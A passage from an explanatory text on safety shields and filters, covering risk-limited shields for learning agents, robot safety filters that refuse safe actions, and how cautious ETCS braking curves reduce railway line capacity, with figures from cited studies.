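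A **pessimistic shield** assumes that the controller would have taken the most dangerous action everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only after the controller has passed up enough earlier risks to offset it. It is therefore strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it may block any choice that an unsafe controller could also have made up to that point. In the coin example, it blocks both fatal actions, including those of A and B.

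A **saturated shield** is strongly safe, but allowing any further controller would break the limit. The same world can have many saturated shields. In the coin example, one allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. The designer has to decide which is more useful to allow, as with the robot's two shortcuts.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general method for computing one, so they approximate it. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a list of decisions the controller has made. They allow each decision if even the worst controller would still stay within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant decision added early can use up risk that a valuable one would have needed later.

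The list can come from recorded runs (the offline version) or grow while the machine operates (the online version). The online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. It can't safely start allowing the choice during the same run. If it did so in the coin example, it would approve the fatal action on whichever side the machine was, and C would again fail every time.

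### How much freedom the shields leave

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four small simulated tasks. In one, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and passes through a zone where it can hit other drones. The table shows results for an agent that ignores safety and fails 24.0% of the time without a shield. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of failure.

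| Shield | 1% limit | 5% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 20.7%, fails 0% | 20.7%, fails 0% | 20.7%, fails 0% |
| Pessimistic | 20.7%, fails 0% | 20.7%, fails 0% | 20.7%, fails 0% |
| Online | 21.4%, fails 0.9% | 25.4%, fails 4.9% | 53.8%, fails 16.0% |
| Offline | 21.8%, fails 1.0% | 25.9%, fails 5.0% | 65.6%, fails 20.0% |
| Checks each step | 21.1%, fails 0.1% | 21.1%, fails 0.1% | 100%, fails 24.0% |
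| Optimistic | 59.1%, fails 16.1% | 81.3%, fails 23.4% | 100%, fails 24.2% |

The pessimistic shield left the agent no more freedom than a classical shield, and the optimistic shield exceeded every limit on the probability of failure. Checking each step separately was too strict at the lower limits and useless at the 20% limit. With the offline shield, the probability of failure was almost exactly at the limit.

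Tolerating a 1% risk raised this reckless agent's allowed share only from 20.7% to 21.8%. The allowed share of a cautious agent, which failed just 1.4% of the time without a shield, rose much more, from 55.4% with the classical shield to 83.0% with the offline one. As on the simulated highway, a shield interferes far less with a controller that is already fairly safe.

A shield that checks each step sometimes does better than the offline shield. In a larger version of the drone task with a 20% limit, it allowed 91.5% of the reckless agent's choices at a failure rate of 13.9%, while the offline shield allowed only 74.3%. But the results of checking each step are hard to predict. In a battery-management task with a 1% limit, the step-by-step shield allowed every choice, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time.

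The guarantee also takes more data and computing. In most tasks, the offline shield needed about 40,000 recorded steps to become nearly as permissive as it would ever be. The online shield could check 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Even at the lowest rate, each check took only about 1.4 milliseconds.

Heck and colleagues report how many choices each shield allowed but not how much reward the agents earned. The highway tests showed that the number of choices allowed is a poor guide to reward.

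### Spending a risk budget

After the first shortcut, the delivery robot has about 0.2 percentage points of its 1% risk limit left, which is too little for the second. It could still use the remainder by choosing at random, taking the second shortcut with a probability of one quarter. Its total risk would then be almost exactly 1%.

ProSh, a method from Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, works in this way. The agent receives its remaining risk budget as an input, alongside its observations of the world, so it can learn when risk is worth taking. It proposes a probability for each action and a budget to go with it. The shield raises any budget that is lower than the estimated future cost of its action, and then computes the average. If the average is within the remaining budget, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the safest action with probability

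$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q}$$

where $t$ is the average proposed budget, $x$ the remaining budget and $q$ the estimated cost of the safest action. (This leaves out the discounting of future costs.) For the robot at the second shortcut, $t$ = 0.8%, $x$ = 0.2% and $q$ = 0, so $\lambda$ is 75% and the robot takes the shortcut a quarter of the time.

ProSh limits the average cost over many runs, so a single run can exceed the budget. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the average cost equals the probability of a crash.

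Unlike the shields above, ProSh needs no model of the world. It learns to estimate future costs from experience, and its guarantee is only as good as those estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the cost estimates and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a cost shrinks for each step it lies in the future. This margin can be large. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which would double a budget of 10.

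The team tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with budgets of 5 or 10. In four of them, the robot had to either move fast without breaking a speed limit or circle without leaving an area. ProSh stayed within its budget in these four tasks, apart from a few early steps in the circling tasks. Its reward was usually close to that of methods that exceeded the budget.

The loss of performance was clearer in the other two tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. ProSh kept its average cost below the limit, though some runs exceeded it, and got less reward than two methods that kept breaking the limit. PPO-Saute, the only method that was always safe in these tasks, got almost no reward. Like ProSh, it tracks a remaining budget, but it holds every run to the limit, which is much stricter than limiting the average.

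### Shields that have to explore

Most shields in this section depend on known probabilities, which engineers often don't have. Brorholt and colleagues studied agents that are given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. Their system counts outcomes during training, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs.

Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10 and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. (Here "optimistic" refers to uncertain probabilities, not to what the controller would have done elsewhere.)

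A robust shield can keep blocking an action because it has too little data about it, since the agent can't gather more data while the action is blocked. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its training steps and choose at random among all actions. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. Ignoring the shield sometimes leaves the agent unprotected during training, but in most tasks it still had about as many accidents as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

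Robust shields did not always produce safer agents either. In an aircraft task, the agent soon found a mediocre route and collected a lot of data about it. The shield then kept the agent on that route because less explored routes looked riskier, even if some were safer.

The cost of not knowing the probabilities was largest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. Each shield aimed to keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%:

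| Gravity task | Reward | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield that uses the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield that learns the probabilities | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The safety limit lowered the reward by about 10 points, and having to learn the probabilities lowered it by nearly 12 more. More than half of the loss therefore came from uncertainty about the probabilities, which better data could reduce without adding risk.

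The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered as much as the threshold. In the same task, with the limit still at 5%, the learning shield gave these results:

| Steps ahead | Reward | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Extending the shield's look-ahead from 6 steps to 50 prevented almost three quarters of the accidents and reduced the reward by about a fifth. Extending it from 100 to 200 cut the accident rate by only 2.5 percentage points and removed most of the remaining reward. In the task with two roads, shields with look-aheads of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and the accident rate was 40.1%, the same as with no shield. Shields with look-aheads of at least 100 steps kept the agent on the safe road.

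Each shield update also changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to relearn part of its task. In three of the five tasks, reward fell after the first update and then recovered. Updating too often can prevent that recovery. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, agents averaged −10.74 points when the shield changed every 250 runs and 6.17 when it changed every 1,500. In another task, with holes to avoid, updating every 500 runs gave the highest reward, so no single interval was best for every task.

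## Robot safety filters that refuse safe actions

Shields for robots, which robotics papers usually call safety filters, often have to judge danger from camera images. If a safe scene and a dangerous one look the same in those images, a cautious shield has to refuse the same action in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three shields that each missed about 2% of dangerous actions. They refused 16% to 32% of safe actions, and the robot reached its goal in 72% of episodes with the best shield and 32% with the worst.

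### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A shield can be conservative even when it has the exact distance to every obstacle. Many robot shields use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, several earlier methods in effect required $h$ never to fall, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to an obstacle. The modern condition lets $h$ fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form it is

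$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If $h$ is the remaining distance to the obstacle, the robot's approach speed may not exceed $\gamma$ times that distance. When the controller proposes an action that breaks the condition, the shield substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, simulated a Segway that drives up to a wall under this rule. Its shield takes whichever is lower, the desired speed or $\gamma$ times the distance to the wall.

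A robot that always moves at the limit covers the same fraction of the remaining distance in each second. Closing from 4 m to 0.5 m takes

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{4}{0.5} \approx \frac{2.08}{\gamma}$$

| $\gamma$ (per second) | Speed limit at 4 m | Time from 4 m to 0.5 m | Braking needed at 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 m/s | 10.4 s | 0.16 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 2 m/s | 4.2 s | 1 m/s² |
| 1 | 4 m/s | 2.1 s | 4 m/s² |

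Doubling $\gamma$ halves the time but quadruples the braking needed at a given distance. To stay within the shrinking limit, the robot has to slow down at a rate of $\gamma$ times its speed, and doubling $\gamma$ also doubles the speed allowed at that distance. A robot that can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s² can follow the limit from 4 m away with $\gamma$ = 0.5. With $\gamma$ = 1, the limit allows 4 m/s at that distance. A robot moving that fast needs 5.3 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though it has obeyed the limit up to then.

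The lower setting is much slower than the brakes require. If the same robot followed its braking curve exactly, it could cover the distance in about 1.5 seconds instead of 4.2, but that would leave no margin for delays or errors.

In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) tested this trade-off on a simulated robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², using a version of the condition with two equal constants and 100 runs per setting. The robot never collided when the constants were 1 or 2. At 3, it never collided when its top speed was 1 m/s, but it collided in about 30% of runs at higher top speeds. At 5, it collided in 50 to 82% of runs, depending on its top speed. A designer can therefore choose between a slow approach and a low top speed.

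The right $\gamma$ also depends on how quickly the robot can change its speed. Molnar and colleagues proved that the robot stays safe if it starts with enough clearance and its speed controller corrects errors at a rate above $\gamma$. In one of their simulations, a robot avoided two obstacles with $\gamma$ at 0.1 and 0.2 per second but not at 0.5 or 1. They flew a real drone with $\gamma$ at 0.2 per second and note that a higher value might have worked.

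### When safe and dangerous scenes look alike

Many robots cannot directly measure the danger they need to avoid. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A shield with only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had a heat camera always succeeded.

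In another task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. Empty and full bottles look nearly the same on camera until rice spills out. A shield with only a camera can either allow some spills or refuse to tilt empty bottles too.

Information can also be lost after the camera has captured it. Some robots plan with a world model, a neural network that compresses sensor readings such as images into a list of numbers called a latent and predicts how the latent will change. Training rewards the network for accurate predictions, so it may drop details that matter only for safety. If two scenes have the same latent, a shield that works from the latent has to treat them the same way.

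Mootz and colleagues studied this with a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block stands at a random place and appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each action is five pushes. If the shield refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

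The team also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A shield that used the ordinary world model's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

### The smallest share of safe actions a shield must refuse

To measure how conservative a latent forces a shield to be, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions that start from similar latents. Their measure, overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

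Suppose there are 100 safe actions and 20 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 14 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, and they hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%.

This is also the minimum share of safe actions that a shield must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard. Such a shield must refuse B, C and D, which contain five, one and fourteen hazards, so it refuses at least 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 safe actions. A shield that refuses only these three cells refuses exactly 50. The same argument works for any number of cells.

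Blocking the single hazard in cell C means also refusing 15 safe actions. A shield allowed to miss one hazard in 20 could accept C and refuse only 35% of safe actions.

The overlap depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent, so the measure is useful only for comparing latents at the same cell size. A trained shield can also refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap implies, because it can treat actions in the same cell differently and may be allowed to miss a few hazards.

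### Setting the threshold from recorded hazards

Each shield that Mootz and colleagues tested in the maze uses a small neural network, rather than cells, to give every proposed action a danger score, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. The team set the threshold by conformal calibration, which uses recorded hazards to limit the chance of missing a new one.

They took one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes that they had not used for training, and sorted the hazards by score. To miss at most 2% of hazards, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, because 2% of 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

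$$\frac{11}{599} \approx 1.8\%$$

The limit on missed hazards stays the same even if the network is badly trained. But a poor network gives many safe actions high scores too, so the shield refuses more of them.

The number of recorded hazards determines how strict the limit can be. With 598 hazards, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 599, or about 0.17%. A limit of 0.01% would require at least 9,999 recorded hazards.

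The guarantee has two weaknesses. It applies only to hazards like the recorded ones, which came from random actions, but a planner may propose different actions. It is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a shield can meet the limit while missing many of the rarer hazards.

### Three ways to build the shield

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs. The first uses the latent of a world model trained without any information about safety. The second adds safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the shield a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

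| | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three designs missed about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. The first two also missed far more of the hazards that the block caused. Adding safety labels to the world model made little difference.

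With half or twice as many groups of latents, the separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap. Its advantage in refusals depended on how strict the limit was:

| Limit on missed hazards | Safe actions refused, ordinary world model | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

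The choice of design makes little difference at a limit of 20%. At a limit of 0.2%, the shield on the ordinary world model refuses two thirds of all safe actions, because it has to refuse anything that resembles even the least suspicious recorded hazard.

The team then ran the same planner with each shield at the 2% limit. For reference, they also tested a shield that received the exact positions of the ball and the block from the simulator. The goal and stop figures cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact figures cover all 150.

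| Shield | Goal reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Ordinary world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact positions | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached its goal as often as with no shield, and most episodes that would have ended in a wall contact ended with the ball stopped instead. The other two designs roughly halved the number of goals reached, but they also had fewer wall contacts, so some of the separate encoder's extra goals came with slightly more risk.

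The share of safe actions refused is only a rough guide to how well a shield performs in use. The shield with exact positions refused 25.9% of the safe recorded actions, more than the separate encoder, but it did slightly better in the maze. The recorded actions were random, unlike the planner's. All these results come from one maze and one type of world model.

### Holding still, retreating or changing as little as possible

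A robot's behavior after a refusal can matter more than the rule that triggers the refusal. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm that carries a conducting object past a charged battery. If the object touches both terminals at once, it short-circuits the battery. The underlying controller is OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements.

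In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart and directly on the arm's route. The team counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once. They compared four fallbacks, with 192 episodes in most settings. These are the results for a rule that refuses any movement predicted to bring the object within 10 mm of either terminal:

| Fallback | Task completed | Episodes with a hazard | Intervention rate |
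|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 4.7% | 21.2% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 44.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Smallest correction | 45.3% | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| First safe action from a list | 51.6% | 35.9% | 4.0% |

The last fallback tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the proposed movement.

Retreating prevented most hazards with almost no loss of performance. Holding still was no safer and cut the completion rate by two thirds. The intervention rate was twelve times as high with holding still as with retreating, probably because the controller kept proposing much the same movement while the arm stayed in the same place. Retreating moves the arm, so the controller may then propose a different movement.

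The last two fallbacks left far more hazards than retreating, and neither completed significantly more tasks. The same pattern appeared with two other rules.

Changing an action as little as possible doesn't minimise risk, because the shield treats every permitted action as equally safe. When a proposed action breaks the rule, the closest permitted action is at the rule's limit. Here an object 11 mm from both terminals satisfies the 10 mm rule but is still well inside the 20 mm hazard zone, while retreating moves it further away.

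A wider margin helps, but any error in the shield's prediction can still let an object at the edge cross it. Cao and colleagues, for example, assume in their predictions that the object doesn't rotate. They also tested letting the smallest correction use up to 90% of the remaining clearance in one step instead of 50%, which is similar to raising $\gamma$. With a rule that combined two margins, the share of episodes with a hazard rose from 10.9% to 17.7%.

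### When stopping works better than steering

In other tasks, shields that stop the robot do better than shields that steer it. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested both kinds on a simulated arm that had learned three tasks from human demonstrations, adding an object that moved around on the table. One shield slowed or stopped the arm without changing its planned path, and another used a control barrier function to steer the arm away from the object. On average, the arm completed 91% of its tasks without a shield, about 70% with the braking shield and only 4% with the steering shield.

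Controllers that learn from demonstrations often fail in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Steering the arm off its path puts it in such situations, while braking keeps it in familiar positions. The team also designed the controller to receive images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing down alone did not give it unfamiliar data.

The moving object probably explains much of the difference from the battery study. An arm can wait for a moving object to pass and then carry on, but waiting doesn't help with battery terminals because they don't move.

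Retraining the controller can also recover lost performance. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Without a shield, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. A shield based on a control barrier function prevented all collisions, but with one of the two controllers tested, the completion rate fell from 30% to 5% for the sponge task and from 45% to 5% for the drawer task.

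The researchers then trained the controllers on demonstrations that took several routes, without increasing the number of demonstrations. With the same shield, the arm completed 65 to 90% of its runs. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the improvement is large. Much of the performance loss therefore came from the controllers' lack of practice away from the direct route. The shield was still necessary after the new training, because without it one of the retrained controllers collided in 20 to 35% of runs, even with familiar obstacles.

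### Comparing rules across a range of margins

The battery study also shows that comparisons between shields can easily mislead. One rule refuses any movement that would bring the object too close to either terminal. Another refuses only movements that would bring it too close to both. The second rule matches the real danger more closely, and one might expect it to interfere less.

| Rule | Margin | Task completed | Episodes with a hazard |
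|---|---|---|---|
| Too close to either terminal | 5 mm | – | 8.0% |
| Too close to both terminals | 5 mm | – | 31.2% |
| Too close to either terminal | 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Too close to both terminals | 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |

At a margin of 5 mm, the first rule looks about four times as safe. But the same margin is much less strict under the second rule, because the shield acts only when the object is within 5 mm of both terminals. When each rule has a suitable margin, the two perform almost equally well. An object that approaches both terminals nearly always approaches one first, so a wide enough margin around either terminal catches the same dangerous movements.

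To compare safety rules, Cao and colleagues vary each rule's margin and plot task completion against remaining hazards. One rule is better than another only if it completes more tasks at the same level of hazard, or leaves fewer hazards at the same completion rate. Testing too few margins can make the comparison misleading. With terminals 38 mm apart, a combined rule at first seemed to complete 2.4 percentage points more tasks than the simple one. After the team tested more margins for the simple rule, the difference shrank to 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

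A margin that works for one task may not work for another. When a second controller carried a bowl instead, the 10 mm rule with retreat reduced hazards only from 9.4% to 6.2%, and the team concluded that the margin needed retuning.

Measurement errors also reduced both safety and task completion. With typical errors of 20 mm in the positions of the terminals, the 10 mm rule left hazards in 9.4% of episodes instead of 1.6%, and task completion fell from 44.3% to 37.5%. Errors of just 10 mm in the size of the carried object led to even more hazards, in 12.0% of episodes. If the shield underestimates the object's size, it overestimates the distance to both terminals.

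### Overlooking a way out

A shield can also refuse a safe action because it fails to find a safe continuation. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, built a shield that simulates the proposed action followed by hundreds of random continuations. The shield accepts the action if at least one continuation avoids a collision. Otherwise, the robot follows the last safe plan the shield stored.

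The team compared two ways of generating the continuations for a robot among obstacles. The cross-entropy method concentrates them around a single route, and the robot using it deadlocked. The robot reached its goal with Stein variational model predictive control, which pushes groups of continuations apart, so they can cover routes on both sides of an obstacle.

They then counted the starting positions at which each version intervened:

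| Continuations tried | Cross-entropy method | Stein variational method |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | 5,794 | 4,717 |
| 757 | 5,730 | 4,672 |
| 7,569 | 5,601 | 4,549 |

Covering more routes reduced interventions much more than trying more continuations did. The Stein variational method intervened less often with 379 continuations than the cross-entropy method did with 7,569.

Both versions have the same guarantee against needless intervention. With 757 continuations, if the shield intervenes, it is almost certain that at most 10% of the continuations the method could generate are safe. The guarantee does not cover routes the method rarely generates, so it held even for the version that left the robot stuck.

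The team also tested the Stein variational version at a simulated junction, with a learned controller trained to get vehicles across quickly. In 100 test cases with five vehicles, the filter prevented all 15 collisions that would have happened without it, but it intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended safely anyway.

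## Automatic train protection and the capacity of a railway line

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a shield for trains with human drivers. Its onboard computer calculates the train's stopping distance, shows the driver when to brake, and applies the brakes itself if the driver reacts too late. Cautious assumptions about the brakes lengthen the gap between trains, so the line carries fewer trains.

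*Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives an example of a short passenger train travelling at 160 km/h. With one approved method of describing its brakes, the driver gets the signal to brake 2,107 m before the stopping point. With another, the same train with the same brakes gets the signal at 2,464 m, which adds 8 seconds to the gap behind the train in front.

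### Warnings first, then the brakes

Trackside equipment signals to the train how far it may go, either through beacons between the rails (ETCS Level 1) or by radio (Level 2). The onboard computer then calculates a braking curve, which gives, for each point on the track, the highest speed from which the emergency brakes can still stop the train in time. Several times a second, it compares the train's measured position and speed with this curve.

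The driver is the underlying controller, and braking is the fallback. In the example, the driver first sees an indication to brake 9 seconds before the permitted speed starts to fall. A driver who ignores it and exceeds the permitted speed gets a more visible warning and then an audible one. The emergency brakes come on 4 seconds of travel past the permitted limit. Some trains apply their ordinary service brakes first, because frequent emergency stops can damage the train and the track.

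The 2,107 m break down as follows:

| Part of the distance | Length |
|---|---|
| Indication to the driver (9 s) | 400 m |
| Time to correct excess speed (4 s) | 178 m |
| Possible error in the measured speed | 81 m |
| Emergency brakes building up force (3.5 s) | 156 m |
| Downhill slope of 1% | 144 m |
| Brakes that perform below their nominal level on dry rails | 310 m |
| Poorer grip on wet rails | 77 m |
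| Braking at the nominal rate | 760 m |

On level track, the emergency brakes would nominally need only 36% of the distance. The largest safety margin, 310 m, covers uncertainty about how well the brakes will work.

Infrastructure managers, the companies that run the tracks, can also decide when the shield releases the brakes. DB Netz (2022), then Germany's main infrastructure manager, specifies that the emergency brakes on its radio-based lines release as soon as the danger condition clears. On its beacon-based lines, where drivers still follow lineside signals and ETCS supervises in the background, the brakes release only once the train has stopped. Hobbs and colleagues would call the first setting unlatched and the second latched.

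### How much braking to count on

For trains of fixed composition, the computer calculates a safe deceleration, meaning one the train should achieve with a chosen level of confidence:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{nominal}} \times K_{\text{dry}} \times \left[K_{\text{wet}} + w\,(1-K_{\text{wet}})\right]$$

Here $a_{\text{nominal}}$ is the deceleration with all emergency brakes working. $K_{\text{dry}}$ allows for worn or failed components, and $K_{\text{wet}}$ for slippery rails. The computer then adds the effect of the slope.

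The train operator supplies $K_{\text{dry}}$ and $K_{\text{wet}}$. Engineers can estimate $K_{\text{dry}}$ by simulating a very large number of emergency stops with random variations in the brakes. The infrastructure manager chooses how much of each margin to use, through two parameters that the track equipment sends to the train:

- **M_NVEBCL** sets the confidence level, from 0 to 9. Level 7 means 99.99999% confidence, so the train may overrun the supervised point in one of 10 million emergency stops. Each further level divides that chance by ten.
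- **M_NVAVADH** is the weight $w$. A value of 0 applies the whole deduction for wet rails, and 1 removes it.

The default settings in ERA's braking-curve calculator are the most cautious. They assume wet rails and a confidence of 99.9999999% (level 9), according to the calculator's handbook (ERA, 2024). DB Netz sets level 7 on radio-based lines and makes no deduction for wet rails. On lines with background supervision, it sets level 1 (90%).

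*ETCS-Bremskurven im Spiegel der Praxis* (Förster, Kümmling and colleagues, 2023) gives the brake data of a regional train used around Stuttgart. The next table shows how the confidence level affects the braking of a three-carriage train 57 m long and a 15-carriage train 266 m long. The stopping distances are for level, dry track and use the deceleration at 160 km/h all the way to a standstill.

| Level | Permitted overruns | 57 m train | 266 m train |
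|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.16 m/s², 850 m | 1.27 m/s², 780 m |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 m/s², 1,000 m | 1.23 m/s², 800 m |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 0.92 m/s², 1,070 m | 1.19 m/s², 830 m |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 0.72 m/s², 1,380 m | 1.14 m/s², 870 m |

Going from level 7 to level 9 adds about 310 m to the braking distance allowed for the short train and about 40 m for the long one. A long train has many separate brakes, so one failure removes little of its braking force, while the same failure removes a large share of a short train's. The strictest setting therefore has little effect on the capacity of a busy line with long trains but a large effect on a line with short ones.

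For some short trains, ETCS calculates with an emergency deceleration even lower than the 0.7 m/s² that German timetable planners usually assume for everyday braking.

### From braking distance to trains per hour

The short train's values at levels 7 and 9 are close to 0.9 and 0.7 m/s². From 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s, the stopping distances at these two rates are

$$\frac{44.4^2}{2 \times 0.9} \approx 1{,}100 \text{ m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{44.4^2}{2 \times 0.7} \approx 1{,}410 \text{ m}$$

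A following train needs more room than this. Signalling divides the line into blocks, and a block becomes free only once the whole train has left it. In this example, the blocks are 500 m long and the trains are 57 m long. The time allowances are 13 seconds for the driver's indication and warnings, 1 second for the brakes to build up, and 7 seconds for the signalling and radio to report that a block is free.

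| | 0.9 m/s² assumed | 0.7 m/s² assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 1,097 m | 1,411 m |
| Distance covered in 21 s | 933 m | 933 m |
| Block and train length | 557 m | 557 m |
| Spacing, front to front | 2,587 m | 2,901 m |
| Time between trains | 58 s | 65 s |
| Trains per hour | 62 | 55 |

The lower deceleration reduces the line's capacity by 7 trains an hour, or 11%, although no train runs more slowly. The calculation treats the end of the free track as fixed, much as a cautious shield in a car treats the car ahead as stationary.

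These are upper limits for trains that never stop, and real timetables need spare time between trains. The loss also shrinks at lower speeds. The extra time between trains is

$$\frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.7}-\frac{1}{0.9}\right)$$

which comes to 7.1 seconds at 160 km/h but only 3.5 seconds at 80 km/h. Förster and colleagues point out that the tightest spots on a real line are often platforms and station approaches, where trains move more slowly. There, cautious brake assumptions cost less than the table suggests.

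Slowing all the trains down can recover some capacity. With an assumed braking rate of 0.7 m/s², the line in the example carries the most trains at about 100 km/h, when 59 an hour can pass instead of 55. Passengers' journeys would then take longer.

Shorter blocks avoid that trade-off. Shrinking the blocks from 500 m to 200 m reduces the spacing between trains by 300 m, which almost exactly offsets the longer braking distance. The line can again carry about 62 trains an hour at full speed with the cautious brake setting.

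### Promised gains and reported losses

According to Deine Bahn's *Digitaler Knoten Stuttgart* (2021), the German railway industry often heard that ETCS and related technology would raise capacity by up to 35% without new track. The infrastructure manager DB InfraGO (2024) later reported that its 520 km of ETCS lines had apparently not increased capacity anywhere and had tended to reduce it.

Flatter braking curves caused only part of the loss, by making trains brake earlier. DB InfraGO also blamed the way it had installed the system. It had laid ETCS over the existing signalling without dividing the blocks, and it had accepted much longer processing delays than with older equipment. Trains also faced speed restrictions where they entered ETCS lines.

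Older versions of the specification caused part of the problem because they left the braking calculation to equipment manufacturers, who often added overly large margins. The current specification standardises the calculation and offers the two methods from the opening example. The train-specific method uses measured decelerations and the correction factors above. The generic method converts a single figure for the train's braking power into a standard curve, and is suited to trains whose carriages change from day to day.

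Förster and colleagues compared the two methods for four types of train in the Stuttgart project, Germany's first attempt to equip a large rail hub with ETCS throughout. In Germany the generic method assumes that the emergency brakes take at least 5.77 seconds to build up. On these trains they actually took between 0.89 and 1.9 seconds. As a result, a train using the generic method may have to start braking for a lower speed limit up to 5 seconds earlier.

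This costs running time as well as capacity. A train that brakes 5 seconds too early from 160 to 100 km/h covers 222 m at the lower speed instead of the higher one, and loses

$$\frac{222}{27.8} - \frac{222}{44.4} \approx 3 \text{ s}$$

at each such speed limit.

The generic method allowed closer spacing at high speed and downhill, while the train-specific method did better at low speed and uphill. The generic method sometimes assumes stronger braking than the train can deliver, but its long build-up time compensates for this. The team chose the train-specific method for most configurations, especially for the long trains that run at the busiest times.

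ETCS also adapts the braking point to each train. With lineside signals, every driver has to start braking at the same place, so a train with good brakes starts earlier than it needs to and one with poor brakes has to run more slowly all along the line. Förster and colleagues found that under ETCS, trains with good brakes can often start braking later, especially below 160 km/h. With shorter blocks as well, they expected trains to run closer together and journeys to take slightly less time than with conventional signalling.

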